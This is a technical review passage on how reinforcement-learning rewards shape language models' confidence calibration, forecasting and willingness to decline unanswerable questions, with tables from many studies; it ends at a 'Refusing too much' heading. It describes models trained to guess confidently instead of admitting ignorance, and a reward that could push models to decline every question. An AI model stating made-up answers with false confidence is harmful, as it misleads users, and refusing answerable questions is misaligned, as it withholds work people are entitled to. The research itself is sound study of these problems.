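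The model did become more certain during GRPO training, with average token confidence rising from about 0.88 to above 0.98 and its variance falling from 0.006 to about 0.001. The paper defines this confidence as the product of all the token probabilities, but responses averaged more than 1,000 tokens, so a product of 0.88 would require nearly every token to have a probability of almost exactly 1. The figures are more likely per-token averages. If so, the model was still far from collapse, since a response of 1,300 tokens at 0.98 each has a probability of about 4 in a trillion.

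It is less clear that GRPO made overconfidence worse. Average ECE fell from 0.311 to 0.248, but this could simply reflect higher accuracy, so the researchers also measured positive calibration error, which counts only the groups of answers where confidence exceeds accuracy. It rose from 0.312 to 0.362. But by the paper's definition, positive calibration error is part of ECE and can't exceed it, so 0.362 and 0.248 can't both be right for the same answers and groups.

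### Do accuracy and calibration pull in opposite directions?

The other proposition is that when a model is overconfident, the update that most improves accuracy makes calibration worse. The argument is that correct solutions tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones, so making correct solutions more common raises average confidence, which was already too high.

The derivation leaves out the fact that accuracy rises too. Let *a* be accuracy, *c* average confidence, and *g* the difference between average confidence in right solutions and in wrong ones. Measure miscalibration by (*c* − *a*)², which satisfies the proof's conditions. The proof compares the direction that raises accuracy with the direction that improves calibration, and a negative result means they conflict. With accuracy held fixed in the calibration term, as in the paper, the result is

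$$-2\,(c-a)\,a(1-a)\,g$$

which is negative for an overconfident model. If accuracy can change, it becomes

$$2\,(c-a)\,a(1-a)\,(1-g)$$

Confidence lies between 0 and 1, so *g* can't exceed 1, and this is never negative for an overconfident model. The conflict therefore disappears with this measure. For example, a model that is right 60% of the time, with a confidence of 0.95 when right and 0.85 when wrong, has an average confidence of 0.91, which is 0.31 too high. If its accuracy rises to 70%, its average confidence rises only to 0.92, which is 0.22 too high.

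RLCR's reward gives a model little for improving on problems it usually fails. The large losses on AIME and LiveCodeBench fit this narrower conflict better than a general conflict between accuracy and calibration.

### Why the cost differs between studies

Lee and Lee reran RLCR and correctness-only training while testing their own method, RL-ARC. With theirs, there are ten comparisons in which the test tasks resemble the training data:

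| Study | Model | Task | Accuracy, correctness only | Accuracy, RLCR | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Math | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.2 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.9 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen3-8B | Math | 66.6% | 66.0% | 0.6 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 56.3% | 54.7% | 1.6 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | Math | 56.9% | 54.8% | 2.0 |
| | Llama-8B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | Math | 59.5% | 52.1% | 7.4 |
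| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Code | 51.4% | 48.2% | 3.2 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Math | 14.1% | 10.6% | 3.5 |
| | Qwen3-8B | Math | 60.4% | 56.5% | 3.9 |
| | Qwen3-14B | Math | 64.3% | 59.8% | 4.5 |

RLCR was less accurate in all ten, so it probably reduces accuracy somewhat, but the size of the reduction is much less certain. Small tests exaggerate some of the differences, including the largest, the distilled Llama model's 7.4 points. Two-thirds of that difference comes from the 2023 AMC set, where RLCR solved 10 fewer of the 40 problems.

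A loss of two or three points of accuracy in a single run could be chance, since accuracy varied by about that much across settings of both methods. When Ma and colleagues changed λ in DCPO, accuracy ranged from 58.7% to 61.1%, although λ affects only the confidence target, which never directly updates the reasoning. In RL-ARC, different weights for the confidence terms gave accuracies from 54.1% to 57.6%, with no clear trend.

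Difficulty explains only part of the pattern. The clearest loss was on MATH-500 with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which solved 36.3% of the problems after GRPO and 28.8% after RLCR. Qwen3-8B, which solved 90% of them, lost almost nothing, but Qwen3-14B lost 2.4 points even though it solved 95% after GRPO.

Training details may also matter. Lee and Lee used the same base model and learning rate as Damani and colleagues, and problems from the same collection. On the three math tests both studies used, accuracy in Lee and Lee's study averaged about 73% with correctness-only training and 71% with RLCR, a loss of 2 points compared with 0.2 in the original study. One difference is that Damani and colleagues sampled 32 solutions per problem, while both later studies sampled eight. A larger group gives a steadier average, so an occasional wrong solution with a well-chosen confidence does less damage.

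Damani and colleagues also left out GRPO's usual division of rewards by their standard deviation within the group, a step that can itself bias confidence. Ma and colleagues include this division in their description of GRPO. If all eight solutions to a problem are wrong, a correctness-only reward produces no update. With RLCR, the rewards still differ slightly because the stated confidences do, and the division turns those differences into full-sized updates to the reasoning. No study has changed only the group size or only this division, so we don't know how much either contributes.

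The loss doesn't generally extend to other subjects. Lee and Lee trained the same four models with each reward. On unfamiliar tasks, RLCR was more accurate than correctness-only training for three of the models, by 1.7 to 4.1 points, and less accurate for the fourth, by 1.6 points.

### Adding confidence in the reasoning

RL-ARC asks the model for two numbers, its confidence *q* in the answer and its confidence *c* in the reasoning. The reward is the same as RLCR's, minus an extra penalty:

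$$0.4\,(q-c)^2\ \text{if the answer is right}$$
$$0.15\,c^2\ \text{if it is wrong}$$

Lee and Lee designed it to stop a model from having high confidence in an answer but low confidence in the reasoning behind it. Nothing checks whether the reasoning is correct, so the model's only feedback on its reasoning is whether the answer was right.

The extra penalty also makes the reward slightly improper, because a model does best by stating an answer confidence a little below its actual chance of being right. The gap is largest when that chance is 50%, where the best confidence to state is about 47%, and it is less than 3 points at every other level. This small push toward lower confidence may help models that tend to be overconfident.

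These are the results after training on math:

| Model | Method | Accuracy, math | ECE, math | Accuracy, other subjects | ECE, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLCR | 54.8% | 0.22 | 46.0% | 0.20 |
| | RL-ARC | 56.5% | 0.18 | 47.3% | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B | RLCR | 66.0% | 0.16 | 51.0% | 0.22 |
| | RL-ARC | 66.1% | 0.15 | 51.6% | 0.17 |
| Distilled Llama-8B | RLCR | 52.1% | 0.29 | 42.1% | 0.28 |
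| | RL-ARC | 56.7% | 0.25 | 43.3% | 0.19 |

RL-ARC was better than RLCR on every measure in the table, though it was still less accurate on math than correctness-only training. The accuracy gains over RLCR are within the range that its own settings produced, so the calibration gains on other subjects are the stronger result.

The researchers shuffled RL-ARC's confidences at random among its answers to test whether it had only learned a better overall spread of confidences. On math, shuffling raised ECE only from 0.18 to 0.19, still below RLCR's 0.22, so most of the improvement came from the spread. On other subjects, shuffling raised ECE from 0.16 to 0.19, close to RLCR's 0.20, so most of the improvement came from how RL-ARC matched confidences to individual answers.

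Calibration improved mainly because of the penalty on wrong answers. Used alone, that penalty gave an ECE of 0.15 on other subjects, while the penalty on right answers alone gave 0.21. This is odd, because a model trained with only the wrong-answer penalty does best by always stating a reasoning confidence of 0, and nothing links that number to its confidence in the answer. Perhaps learning to state low confidence in its reasoning also makes the model more likely to state low confidence in its answer.

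### Calibrating only the final token

Yaldiz and colleagues at Amazon also give reasoning and confidence separate training signals, but their method works on token confidence. The token that states the decision would otherwise just repeat the reasoning's conclusion, so they train that token with cross-entropy and the reasoning with GRPO. The cross-entropy target puts all the probability on the decision if it was right, and spreads the probability evenly over all the options if it was wrong.

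The even spread avoids a contradiction. If the target were the correct option, the model might learn to reason its way to B and then write C. But it also leaves the model too confident. For a decision that is right with probability *p* among *K* options, the loss is lowest at a confidence of

$$p+\frac{1-p}{K}$$

With four options and a 60% chance of being right, that is 0.7. On a yes/no decision with an 80% chance, it is 0.9.

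They trained three sizes of Qwen3 on 500 examples each of commonsense questions and content moderation (deciding whether a prompt is safe), and tested each on familiar and unfamiliar datasets. Averaged over the twelve combinations of model and test, the results were:

| Method | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Before finetuning | 80.1% | 0.182 |
| SFT | 83.2% | 0.063 |
| GRPO | 86.0% | 0.133 |
| GRPO with calibrated decision token | 86.3% | 0.085 |

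Average accuracy did not fall, and ECE was lower than GRPO's in all twelve cases. SFT was still better calibrated on average, though about 3 points less accurate. The method lowered accuracy on CommonsenseQA, one of the training tasks, from 81.8% to 79.2% for the 4B model and from 83.8% to 82.4% for the 8B model.

This approach suits tasks with a fixed list of options. A math answer can be any number and often takes several tokens, so it has no obvious set of alternatives to spread the probability over.

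### Separate confidence for seeing and reasoning

Models that answer questions about images can fail by misreading the image or by reasoning badly about it. In *VL-Calibration*, Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026) have the model describe the image and then reason about it, with a confidence score for each part. The overall confidence in the answer is the harmonic mean of the two scores, which is closer to the lower one. For example, scores of 0.9 for the description and 0.3 for the reasoning give 0.45.

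The researchers have no answer key for whether the model saw the image correctly, so they estimate it. They hide 80% of the image and measure how much the model's token probabilities change. A large change suggests that the description depends on the image rather than on a guess from the question. They combine the size of this change with how concentrated the probabilities were, and reward the model when its visual confidence matches the combined estimate. When a response is wrong, they also penalize the tokens of the description more where this estimate is low.

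On 13 sets of visual questions, Qwen3-VL-4B gave these averages:

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 70.4% | 0.167 | 0.694 |
| RLCR with two confidence scores | 70.1% | 0.164 | 0.682 |
| With the estimate of visual certainty | 71.5% | 0.121 | 0.751 |
| With adjusted token penalties as well | 72.7% | 0.098 | 0.763 |

Splitting the confidence in two did not improve results by itself. The improvement came from the new information about whether the model was using the image, and accuracy and calibration rose together. Xiao and colleagues also report that RLCR was their strongest baseline in both reasoning and calibration, ahead of correctness-only training. In this setting, rewarding confidence did not visibly reduce accuracy.

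That is more surprising because their method counts the Brier score for the answer twice as heavily as correctness. This weighting rewards giving up on hard questions, and it sharply lowered accuracy in Tan and colleagues' tests with missing evidence. Here, accuracy rose even on the hardest sets, such as MathVision, where it went from 44.0% with the best baseline to 48.3%. An incentive to give up evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will learn to do so, particularly if it starts out confident and rarely tries a confidence of zero.

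## Predicting chance outcomes: when a sound reward still produces overconfidence

A training algorithm can distort a reward's effect on a model. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) rewarded models with a strictly proper score for predicting the probability of a yes/no outcome. This is uncertainty-aware finetuning, but standard GRPO still made the models severely overconfident. The cause was dividing each group's rewards by their standard deviation, a GRPO step that Damani and colleagues left out.

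### Two tasks with uncertain outcomes

In both of the study's tasks, the reward was the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. The first task was artificial, with 10,000 questions in 20 categories. Each category had a hidden chance of "yes", drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and each answer was drawn at random using that chance. A small table stood in for the language model. For each category, it held the probability of stating each number from 0.01 to 0.99.

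The second task used data from a biology experiment that lowered the activity of one gene at a time in human cells. Each prompt gave Qwen3-4B the name of the lowered gene and a list of 15 other genes that mark a pattern of cell activity. The model then output the probability, from 1% to 99%, that lowering the first gene would strongly affect the pattern. Half of the examples showed strong effects, and the genes lowered in the test examples were not lowered in any training example.

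The researchers compared standard GRPO, GRPO without the division, and two other algorithms. RLOO compares each reward with the average of the other samples' rewards, and PPO compares it with an estimate from a second trained model. ECE here compares the predicted chance of "yes" with how often "yes" occurred, and AUROC measures how well the predictions separate the two outcomes:

| Algorithm | ECE, artificial | ECE, genes | AUROC, artificial | AUROC, genes | Accuracy, artificial | Accuracy, genes |
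|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| GRPO without division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

Accuracy, which counts any prediction above 0.5 as "yes", was almost the same for all four, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the overconfidence.

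On the artificial task, standard GRPO ended up predicting 0.99 for every category with a true chance above 0.5 and 0.01 for every category below it. When the hidden chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the likelier outcome occurs 75% of the time on average, so these predictions give an ECE of 0.24. With only two distinct predictions, AUROC is 0.75. Both values match GRPO's scores, so the collapse to two predictions accounts for the loss of discrimination as well as calibration.

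Bereket and Leskovec also found that clipping, a limit on the size of each update, did not cause the overconfidence. On the artificial task, GRPO's ECE was 0.239 with or without clipping, and the other algorithms' ECE never exceeded 0.008.

The gene result shows GRPO at convergence, where it performs worse than it did earlier in training. Its reward on validation questions began to fall early, but the researchers kept training to see where it would converge. For the other algorithms, they used the version with the best validation reward. A developer who tracked the proper score on held-out questions would have noticed the problem and could have stopped sooner.

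### How the division cancels the penalty for overconfidence

Under GRPO, a single outcome scores every prediction in a group. Let *p* be the true chance of "yes", and suppose the predictions cluster around *m* with a small standard deviation *d*. Over such a narrow range the log score is almost a straight line. After a "yes", a prediction *q* earns about (*q* − *m*)/*m* more than the group's average. After a "no", it earns about (*q* − *m*)/(1 − *m*) less. Weighted by how often each outcome occurs, its average advantage is

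$$(q-m)\left[\frac{p}{m}-\frac{1-p}{1-m}\right]$$

The bracketed term determines how training moves the cluster. It is positive when *m* is below *p*, negative when *m* is above *p*, and zero when they are equal, so the predictions settle at the true chance.

The rewards have a standard deviation of *d*/*m* after a "yes" and *d*/(1 − *m*) after a "no". Dividing by these turns the two advantages into (*q* − *m*)/*d* and −(*q* − *m*)/*d*, and the average becomes

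$$(q-m)\,\frac{2p-1}{d}$$

The push no longer depends on where the cluster is. Unless *p* is exactly 0.5, it never vanishes, and it drives the predictions all the way to one end. If the true chance is 0.8 and the spread is 0.02, the push is:

| Current prediction | Without division | With division |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | +0.83 | +30 |
| 0.8 | 0 | +30 |
| 0.9 | −1.11 | +30 |
| 0.95 | −3.16 | +30 |

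A group of two predictions shows the same thing without any approximation. Suppose they are 0.85 and 0.95, and the true chance is still 0.8. After a "yes", 0.95 scores 0.11 more than 0.85, and after a "no", it scores 1.10 less. On average it scores 0.13 less, as it should, because it is further from the true chance. But dividing by the standard deviation gives the higher-scoring prediction +1 and the other −1, however large the gap. So 0.95 gets +1 in 80% of cases and −1 in 20%, for an average of +0.6. A proper score discourages overconfidence through rare, large losses, and the division shrinks those losses to the size of the frequent, small gains.

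The factor 2*p* − 1 also appeared in the comparison of SFT, GRPO and DPO, where rewarding the right word produced all-or-nothing confidence. Once the predictions cluster, the division makes a proper score give the model much the same incentive.

Bereket and Leskovec don't assume a tight cluster in their analysis. They find that the division weights the "yes" part of the true advantage by 1/σ₁ and the "no" part by 1/σ₀, where σ₁ and σ₀ are the standard deviations of the rewards after each outcome. Substituting *d*/*m* and *d*/(1 − *m*) gives the formula above. Their result is also approximate, because they assume large groups.

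They then simulated the advantages for a true chance of 0.7. When the predictions were spread evenly over the whole range, GRPO's estimates were nearly correct, because σ₁ and σ₀ were about equal. Once the predictions clustered around 0.7, GRPO overrated the more extreme ones, and the error grew as the predictions moved toward 1. The bias therefore builds up during training and reinforces itself. Without the division, the expected advantage has the correct direction and is only slightly too small, by a factor of (*G* − 1)/*G* for a group of *G* samples.

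### Other scores and more than two outcomes

Bereket and Leskovec trained models only with the log score, but they also simulated the advantages for the Brier score and found a similar bias. They expect the same for strictly proper scores in general, reasoning that these scores are strictly concave (their curves always bend downward). Some proper scores, such as the spherical score, aren't concave, but the tight-cluster argument doesn't need concavity. Any smooth score is almost a straight line over a narrow range, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the line's slope, leaving (2*p* − 1)/*d*.

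In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extend the analysis to any number of outcomes. They show that with large groups, each update moves the model toward a distorted target. This target is each outcome's true probability divided by the standard deviation of the rewards when that outcome occurs, with the results rescaled to sum to 1.

For a tight cluster and two outcomes, the target's odds are the true odds multiplied by the odds of the current prediction. If the true probability and the current prediction are both 0.8, or 4 to 1, the target is 16 to 1, or 0.94. When the model reaches 0.94, the target moves to 64 to 1, or 0.985. Ye and colleagues add that the distortion can also make a forecast less extreme than the true probability. If the current prediction is 0.3, the target is 0.63, below the true 0.8. With two outcomes this effect is temporary, because the target rises as the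 prediction does.

They tested the effect of the division by training GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion parameters, to forecast real events. Many of the questions had more than two possible outcomes, so their Brier score adds up the squared errors for all outcomes and ranges from 0 to 2:

| Reward | Brier score with division | Brier score without division |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.763 | 0.673 |
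| Log | 0.779 | 0.687 |

The untrained model scored 0.731, so training with the division made the forecasts worse. With the log reward, they were slightly worse than giving every outcome the same probability, which scores 0.771. Accuracy didn't differ significantly in either pair. Most of the decline was in calibration, and the forecasts had become too extreme.

The log-reward pair is the cleaner comparison because invalid answers affect the Brier-reward pair more unevenly. With the Brier reward, the model trained with the division gave 121 invalid answers out of 3,188, compared with 3 for the other model. Each invalid answer counts as the worst possible forecast, which explains about half of the gap between those two models' scores.

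### Training on real events

Forecasting suits this kind of training because outcomes become known without anyone having to label them, and the chance of an event is usually well away from 0 and 1. Researchers collect questions that are already settled, such as whether a candidate won an election. They show the model only information from before a cutoff date and score the probability it gives against what happened.

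Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) ran into the overconfidence problem before Bereket and Leskovec explained it. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, they used a Brier reward to train a 14-billion-parameter model on questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. After standard GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the probability range, and some gave a probability of exactly 0 to events that were merely unlikely. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the figure was 7.9%. Such a large difference on the same questions fits Bereket and Leskovec's derivation, although extreme forecasts aren't necessarily wrong.

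Removing the division had a side effect, since some answers then mixed English with Chinese or trailed off into gibberish. The researchers added penalties for such text and trained on about 100,000 further questions. These are the results on 1,265 later questions. ReMax is another algorithm that subtracts a baseline without dividing, and its figures come from averaging seven forecasts:

| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
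|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| GRPO without division | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| ReMax | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Both trained models were better calibrated than o1, a much larger model. The market was still far more accurate, but only slightly better calibrated.

The choice of score matters too, once the division is gone. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained gpt-oss-120b five times on 7,076 questions, changing only the reward. The two Beta scores are proper scores that penalize errors more heavily in a chosen part of the range, at low probabilities for Beta(2,8) and near 0.5 for Beta(8,8). On 965 new questions, the results were:

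| Reward | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.110 | 0.186 | 0.725 |
| Log | 0.043 | 0.165 | 0.741 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.045 | 0.168 | 0.737 |
| Spherical | 0.054 | 0.168 | 0.735 |
| Brier | 0.057 | 0.165 | 0.751 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.095 | 0.173 | 0.737 |

All five scores have the same optimum, but Beta(8,8) did little to improve calibration. Its reward hardly changes between, say, 0.05 and 0.15, so it provides almost no training signal to correct forecasts in that range. Only 28.5% of the test events happened, so many good forecasts are low. The differences among the other four scores are small, and the main comparison used a single run for each score.

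Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* describes training the same model on about 10,000 questions, also without the division. Training was steadier with the Brier score than with the log score, possibly because the Brier penalty has an upper limit. Turtel and colleagues may have avoided this problem by limiting probabilities to between 0.001 and 0.999, which caps the log penalty at about 6.9. The Mantic model's score on a forecasting tournament rose from 38.6 to 45.8, on a scale where always saying 50% scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 100. This is a rescaled log score, so it doesn't separate calibration from discrimination.

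### Better evidence or better probabilities

In these studies, the researchers chose the news the model read. Ye and colleagues let the model search for news itself and trained it on the same event at several dates before the outcome. With a Brier reward and no division, the model's Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626.

To find out why, they gave both versions of the model the articles that each had found, without letting either search further. On the same articles, the trained model's Brier score was about 0.06 better than the untrained model's. Using the trained model's articles instead of the untrained model's improved either model's score by only 0.011 to 0.016. Most of the gain therefore came from the trained model being better at turning evidence into probabilities.

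A model can have a low calibration error and still forecast poorly. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) used GRPO with a Brier reward to train a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model to search and forecast. ECE fell from 0.185 to 0.128, the lowest of any model they tested. The trained model's Brier score was 0.254, slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5's 0.256, but always answering 50% would have scored 0.25. The researchers made the questions hard by keeping only those that the market put between 10% and 90%, yet the market still scored 0.189. They describe their algorithm only as GRPO, so it is unclear whether the remaining calibration error comes from the division.

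*FutureWorld* (2026) trains agents to predict events that have not yet happened and rewards them once the outcomes are known, so they cannot see the answers by accident. It uses GRPO with a Brier reward and reports better predictions after eight days of training.

### Market prices as a substitute for outcomes

A single outcome is noisy evidence of an event's probability. When an event with a 20% chance happens, the reward favors the highest forecast. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2026) found that this noise severely hampered training. Models of up to 14 billion parameters, trained on the outcomes of past questions, ended up answering 50% every time.

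Levy also ran a controlled test with math problems whose answers lie between 25 and 75. One model received a reward for getting close to the answer. For another, the target was randomly set to 0 or 100, with the answer as the percentage chance of 100. After 512 examples, the first model answered about 75% of the problems correctly. The second answered about 65% correctly, slightly fewer than a model trained only on the answer format.

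In a note added in October 2026, Levy regrets keeping the division by the standard deviation and says it weakens these results. The division could explain the math result, because it pushes predictions away from the true percentage. It doesn't obviously explain the forecasts of 50%, since the bias it introduces leads to extreme predictions.

Levy had more success using Polymarket's current price as the target. The division is much less of a problem there because the best forecast for a question is the same in every group, so rescaling the rewards changes the size of the updates but not the forecast at which they reach zero. A model with 1.5 billion parameters came closer to market prices than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model from 2024. But this measures agreement with the market, and a model trained this way also learns the market's mistakes. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*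 (Xu et al., 2026) describes training on prices instead of outcomes as accepting more bias in exchange for less variance.

### Questions without a list of outcomes

Many questions about the future, such as who will become the next prime minister of Ukraine, don't come with a fixed list of answers. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) generated about 52,000 such questions from news articles and trained Qwen3-8B to give an answer and a confidence. They also left out the division and compared three rewards.

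Rewarding only correctness produced confidence estimates so poor that always stating 0 would have scored better. The second reward, which the paper calls "only Brier score", is the same as RLCR's. It improved calibration, but the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40% of samples. Under RLCR, a guess with a 10% chance of being right, stated with 10% confidence, has an expected reward of only 0.01, so there was little incentive to guess.

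Adding a second point for a correct answer raises that to 0.11. With this reward, the model answered "Unknown" in only about 4% of samples. Accuracy was higher than with RLCR's reward, and the Brier score was just as good. Chandak and colleagues report that calibration also improved on SimpleQA, GPQA and MMLU-Pro, none of which involves forecasting.

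## Questions the model cannot answer

The forecasting model that answered "Unknown" in 40% of samples declined to answer questions where a guess had some value. On other questions, a model has almost no chance of being right, and "I don't know" serves the user better than a made-up answer. For example, a user may ask for a birthday that never appeared in the training text, or for the right dose of a dog's medicine without giving the dog's weight.

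### Why guessing pays

A correctness-only reward gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". If the model's best answer has a chance *p* of being right, answering earns *p* on average, so guessing is better than declining however small *p* is. For example, a model that guesses a random date when asked for someone's birthday earns 1/365 on average.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use this argument to explain why finetuned models still state falsehoods confidently. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. They mainly criticize how models are tested rather than how they are trained. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth may give partial credit. A developer who keeps the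 model version that scores best on such tests favors models that guess, whatever the training reward was.

The paper also explains why base models make such errors. Some facts, like most people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it hasn't seen. The share of such facts that appear exactly once in the training text is a good estimate of how often a new question will concern a fact that never appeared. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This bound assumes the model is calibrated in a weak sense, which the cross-entropy loss encourages. A calibrated base model can therefore still write many falsehoods, each with a suitably low probability. To avoid them, the model must also decline to answer when the probability is low.

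### A penalty for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a threshold *t* and subtracting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. "I don't know" still scores 0. The expected score for answering is

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when *p* is above *t*. With *t* at 0.75 the penalty is 3, so a guess with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, and declining is better. (The paper prints this penalty as 2, which would put the threshold at two-thirds.)

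| Threshold | Penalty | Expected score at 60% | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, and several national exams do it. Kalai and colleagues add that the test should state the confidence threshold in each question, and that established benchmarks should adopt the rule, not just specialized tests. If the threshold is hidden, a large penalty favors cautious models and a small one favors bold models. If it is stated, one model can do best at every threshold by adjusting when it declines to answer.

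The penalty only helps a model that can tell which of its answers are doubtful, and no choice of penalty guarantees this ability, called discrimination. Suppose a model is right on 60 of 100 questions and is 60% confident in every answer. At a confidence threshold of 0.75, it should decline every question, which avoids 40 errors but also loses 60 right answers. If it could identify 50 questions on which it is right 90% of the time, it could answer those and decline the rest, giving 45 right answers and 5 errors.

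The argument also shows only that an incentive exists. Kalai and colleagues ran no training experiments, so other studies have to establish whether correctness-only training makes models decline to answer less often.

### What correctness-only training does to refusals

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) used PPO to train each of four models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on about 40,000 competition math problems, all answerable. They told each model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. They then measured refusals on three sets of unanswerable questions. Two sets contain math problems with a flaw, such as a missing number. The third, SelfAware, has factual questions that nobody can answer, such as where all aliens are located.

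Refusals fell for every model on every set. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of the flawed problems in one math set before training and 8% afterwards. Refusal rates were low even before training, so the training mostly worsened an existing fault.

On a question with no answer, a wrong answer and a refusal both receive a reward of 0, so the reward favors neither. The damage must come from the answerable problems, where answering was sometimes rewarded and refusing never was. The models learned to answer everything and carried this over to questions that had no answer.

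*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect on a much wider range of questions. Its 20 datasets contain more than 35,000 questions that a model should decline, including questions with false premises, missing details or no known answer. A second model, which agreed with human annotators 88% of the time, counts a response as declining if it expresses doubt or points out the problem. The main measure is recall, the share of these questions that the tested model declines.

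The successive versions of Tülu 3 allow the most direct comparison. SFT and DPO raised recall on most kinds of question, and the correctness-only stage then lowered it. On questions with missing details, however, recall dropped sharply during SFT, perhaps because the training data contained few such questions.

The benchmark's best-known result is that reasoning models declined to answer 24% less often, on average, than the models they were built from. It comes from two pairs, DeepSeek R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. Both reasoning models learned by imitating worked solutions from stronger models, so a correctness-only reward could have caused the drop only indirectly, if it had taught the stronger models to always produce an answer.

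The reasoning often contained doubts that were missing from the final answer. When s1.1 could reason for longer, its accuracy rose, but its recall stayed flat on one set of flawed math problems and fell on another. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models register internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to decline the unsolvable ones. This suggests that the problem lies partly in the choice of response, which finetuning should be able to change.

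### Teaching a model to decline

An early method, *R-Tuning* (2023), compares a model's answers with the reference answers and finetunes it to express uncertainty on the questions it got wrong. One version keeps the correct answer in the training text and adds whether the model is sure of it. Another replaces the answer with a refusal. Models of 3 to 13 billion parameters trained with the second version refused unanswerable questions at a very high rate, while models with ordinary finetuning or no finetuning rarely refused. Like calibration tuning, R-Tuning builds its training data from the model's errors, but it trains the model to output a refusal instead of a probability.

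Song and colleagues kept reinforcement learning and changed the data. They replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions written by OpenAI's o3-mini and gave a reward of 1 for refusing those. In each cell below, the first figure is for correctness-only training and the second is for training with the unanswerable problems:

| Model | Refused, flawed math (human-written) | Refused, flawed math (by o3-mini) | Refused, SelfAware | Accuracy, MATH-500 | Accuracy, AMC 2023 |
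|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1%, 81% | 1%, 73% | 1%, 94% | 70%, 70% | 55%, 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8%, 85% | 2%, 90% | 9%, 99% | 72%, 72% | 57%, 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0%, 79% | 0%, 75% | 1%, 70% | 43%, 40% | 15%, 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0%, 4% | 0%, 1% | 16%, 35% | 70%, 70% | 57%, 47% |

Three of the four models learned to refuse most flawed problems. The smallest model needed a larger share of flawed problems in its training data, and refused about 90% of them when they made up 30% of that data.

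This reward doesn't remove the incentive to guess on hard questions. Let *u* be the chance that a problem is unanswerable and *p* the chance that the model's answer is right. Refusing earns *u* on average and answering earns *p*. When a problem is clearly solvable but far too hard for the model, *u* is near zero, so a wild guess still earns more on average than refusing. The models learned to spot faulty questions, which is different from knowing the limits of their own ability.

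Other rewards do apply to hard questions, by treating a refusal differently from an error. If a right answer earns *c*, a refusal earns *a* and a wrong answer earns *w*, answering pays when

$$p>\frac{a-w}{c-w}$$

| Reward | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong | Answering pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| *TruthRL* | 1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| Kalai and colleagues, *t* = 0.75 | 1 | 0 | −3 | 75% |
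| *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* | 1 | 1 | 0 | 100% |

*TruthRL* (2025) compared the first two rewards using GRPO. Refusals soon fell to nearly zero with the correctness-only reward but continued at a meaningful rate with the three-level reward. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to a question-answering paper from 2019.

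*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) uses the last reward in the table. A refusal always earns the full point, so this reward alone would favor declining every question. The paper argues that the model instead still gives the answers it is confident in, because that earns the reward with the least change to its behavior. After training, Qwen3-8B declined 55.2% of PopQA, a set of factual questions, and 27.5% of GPQA.

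### Refusing too much

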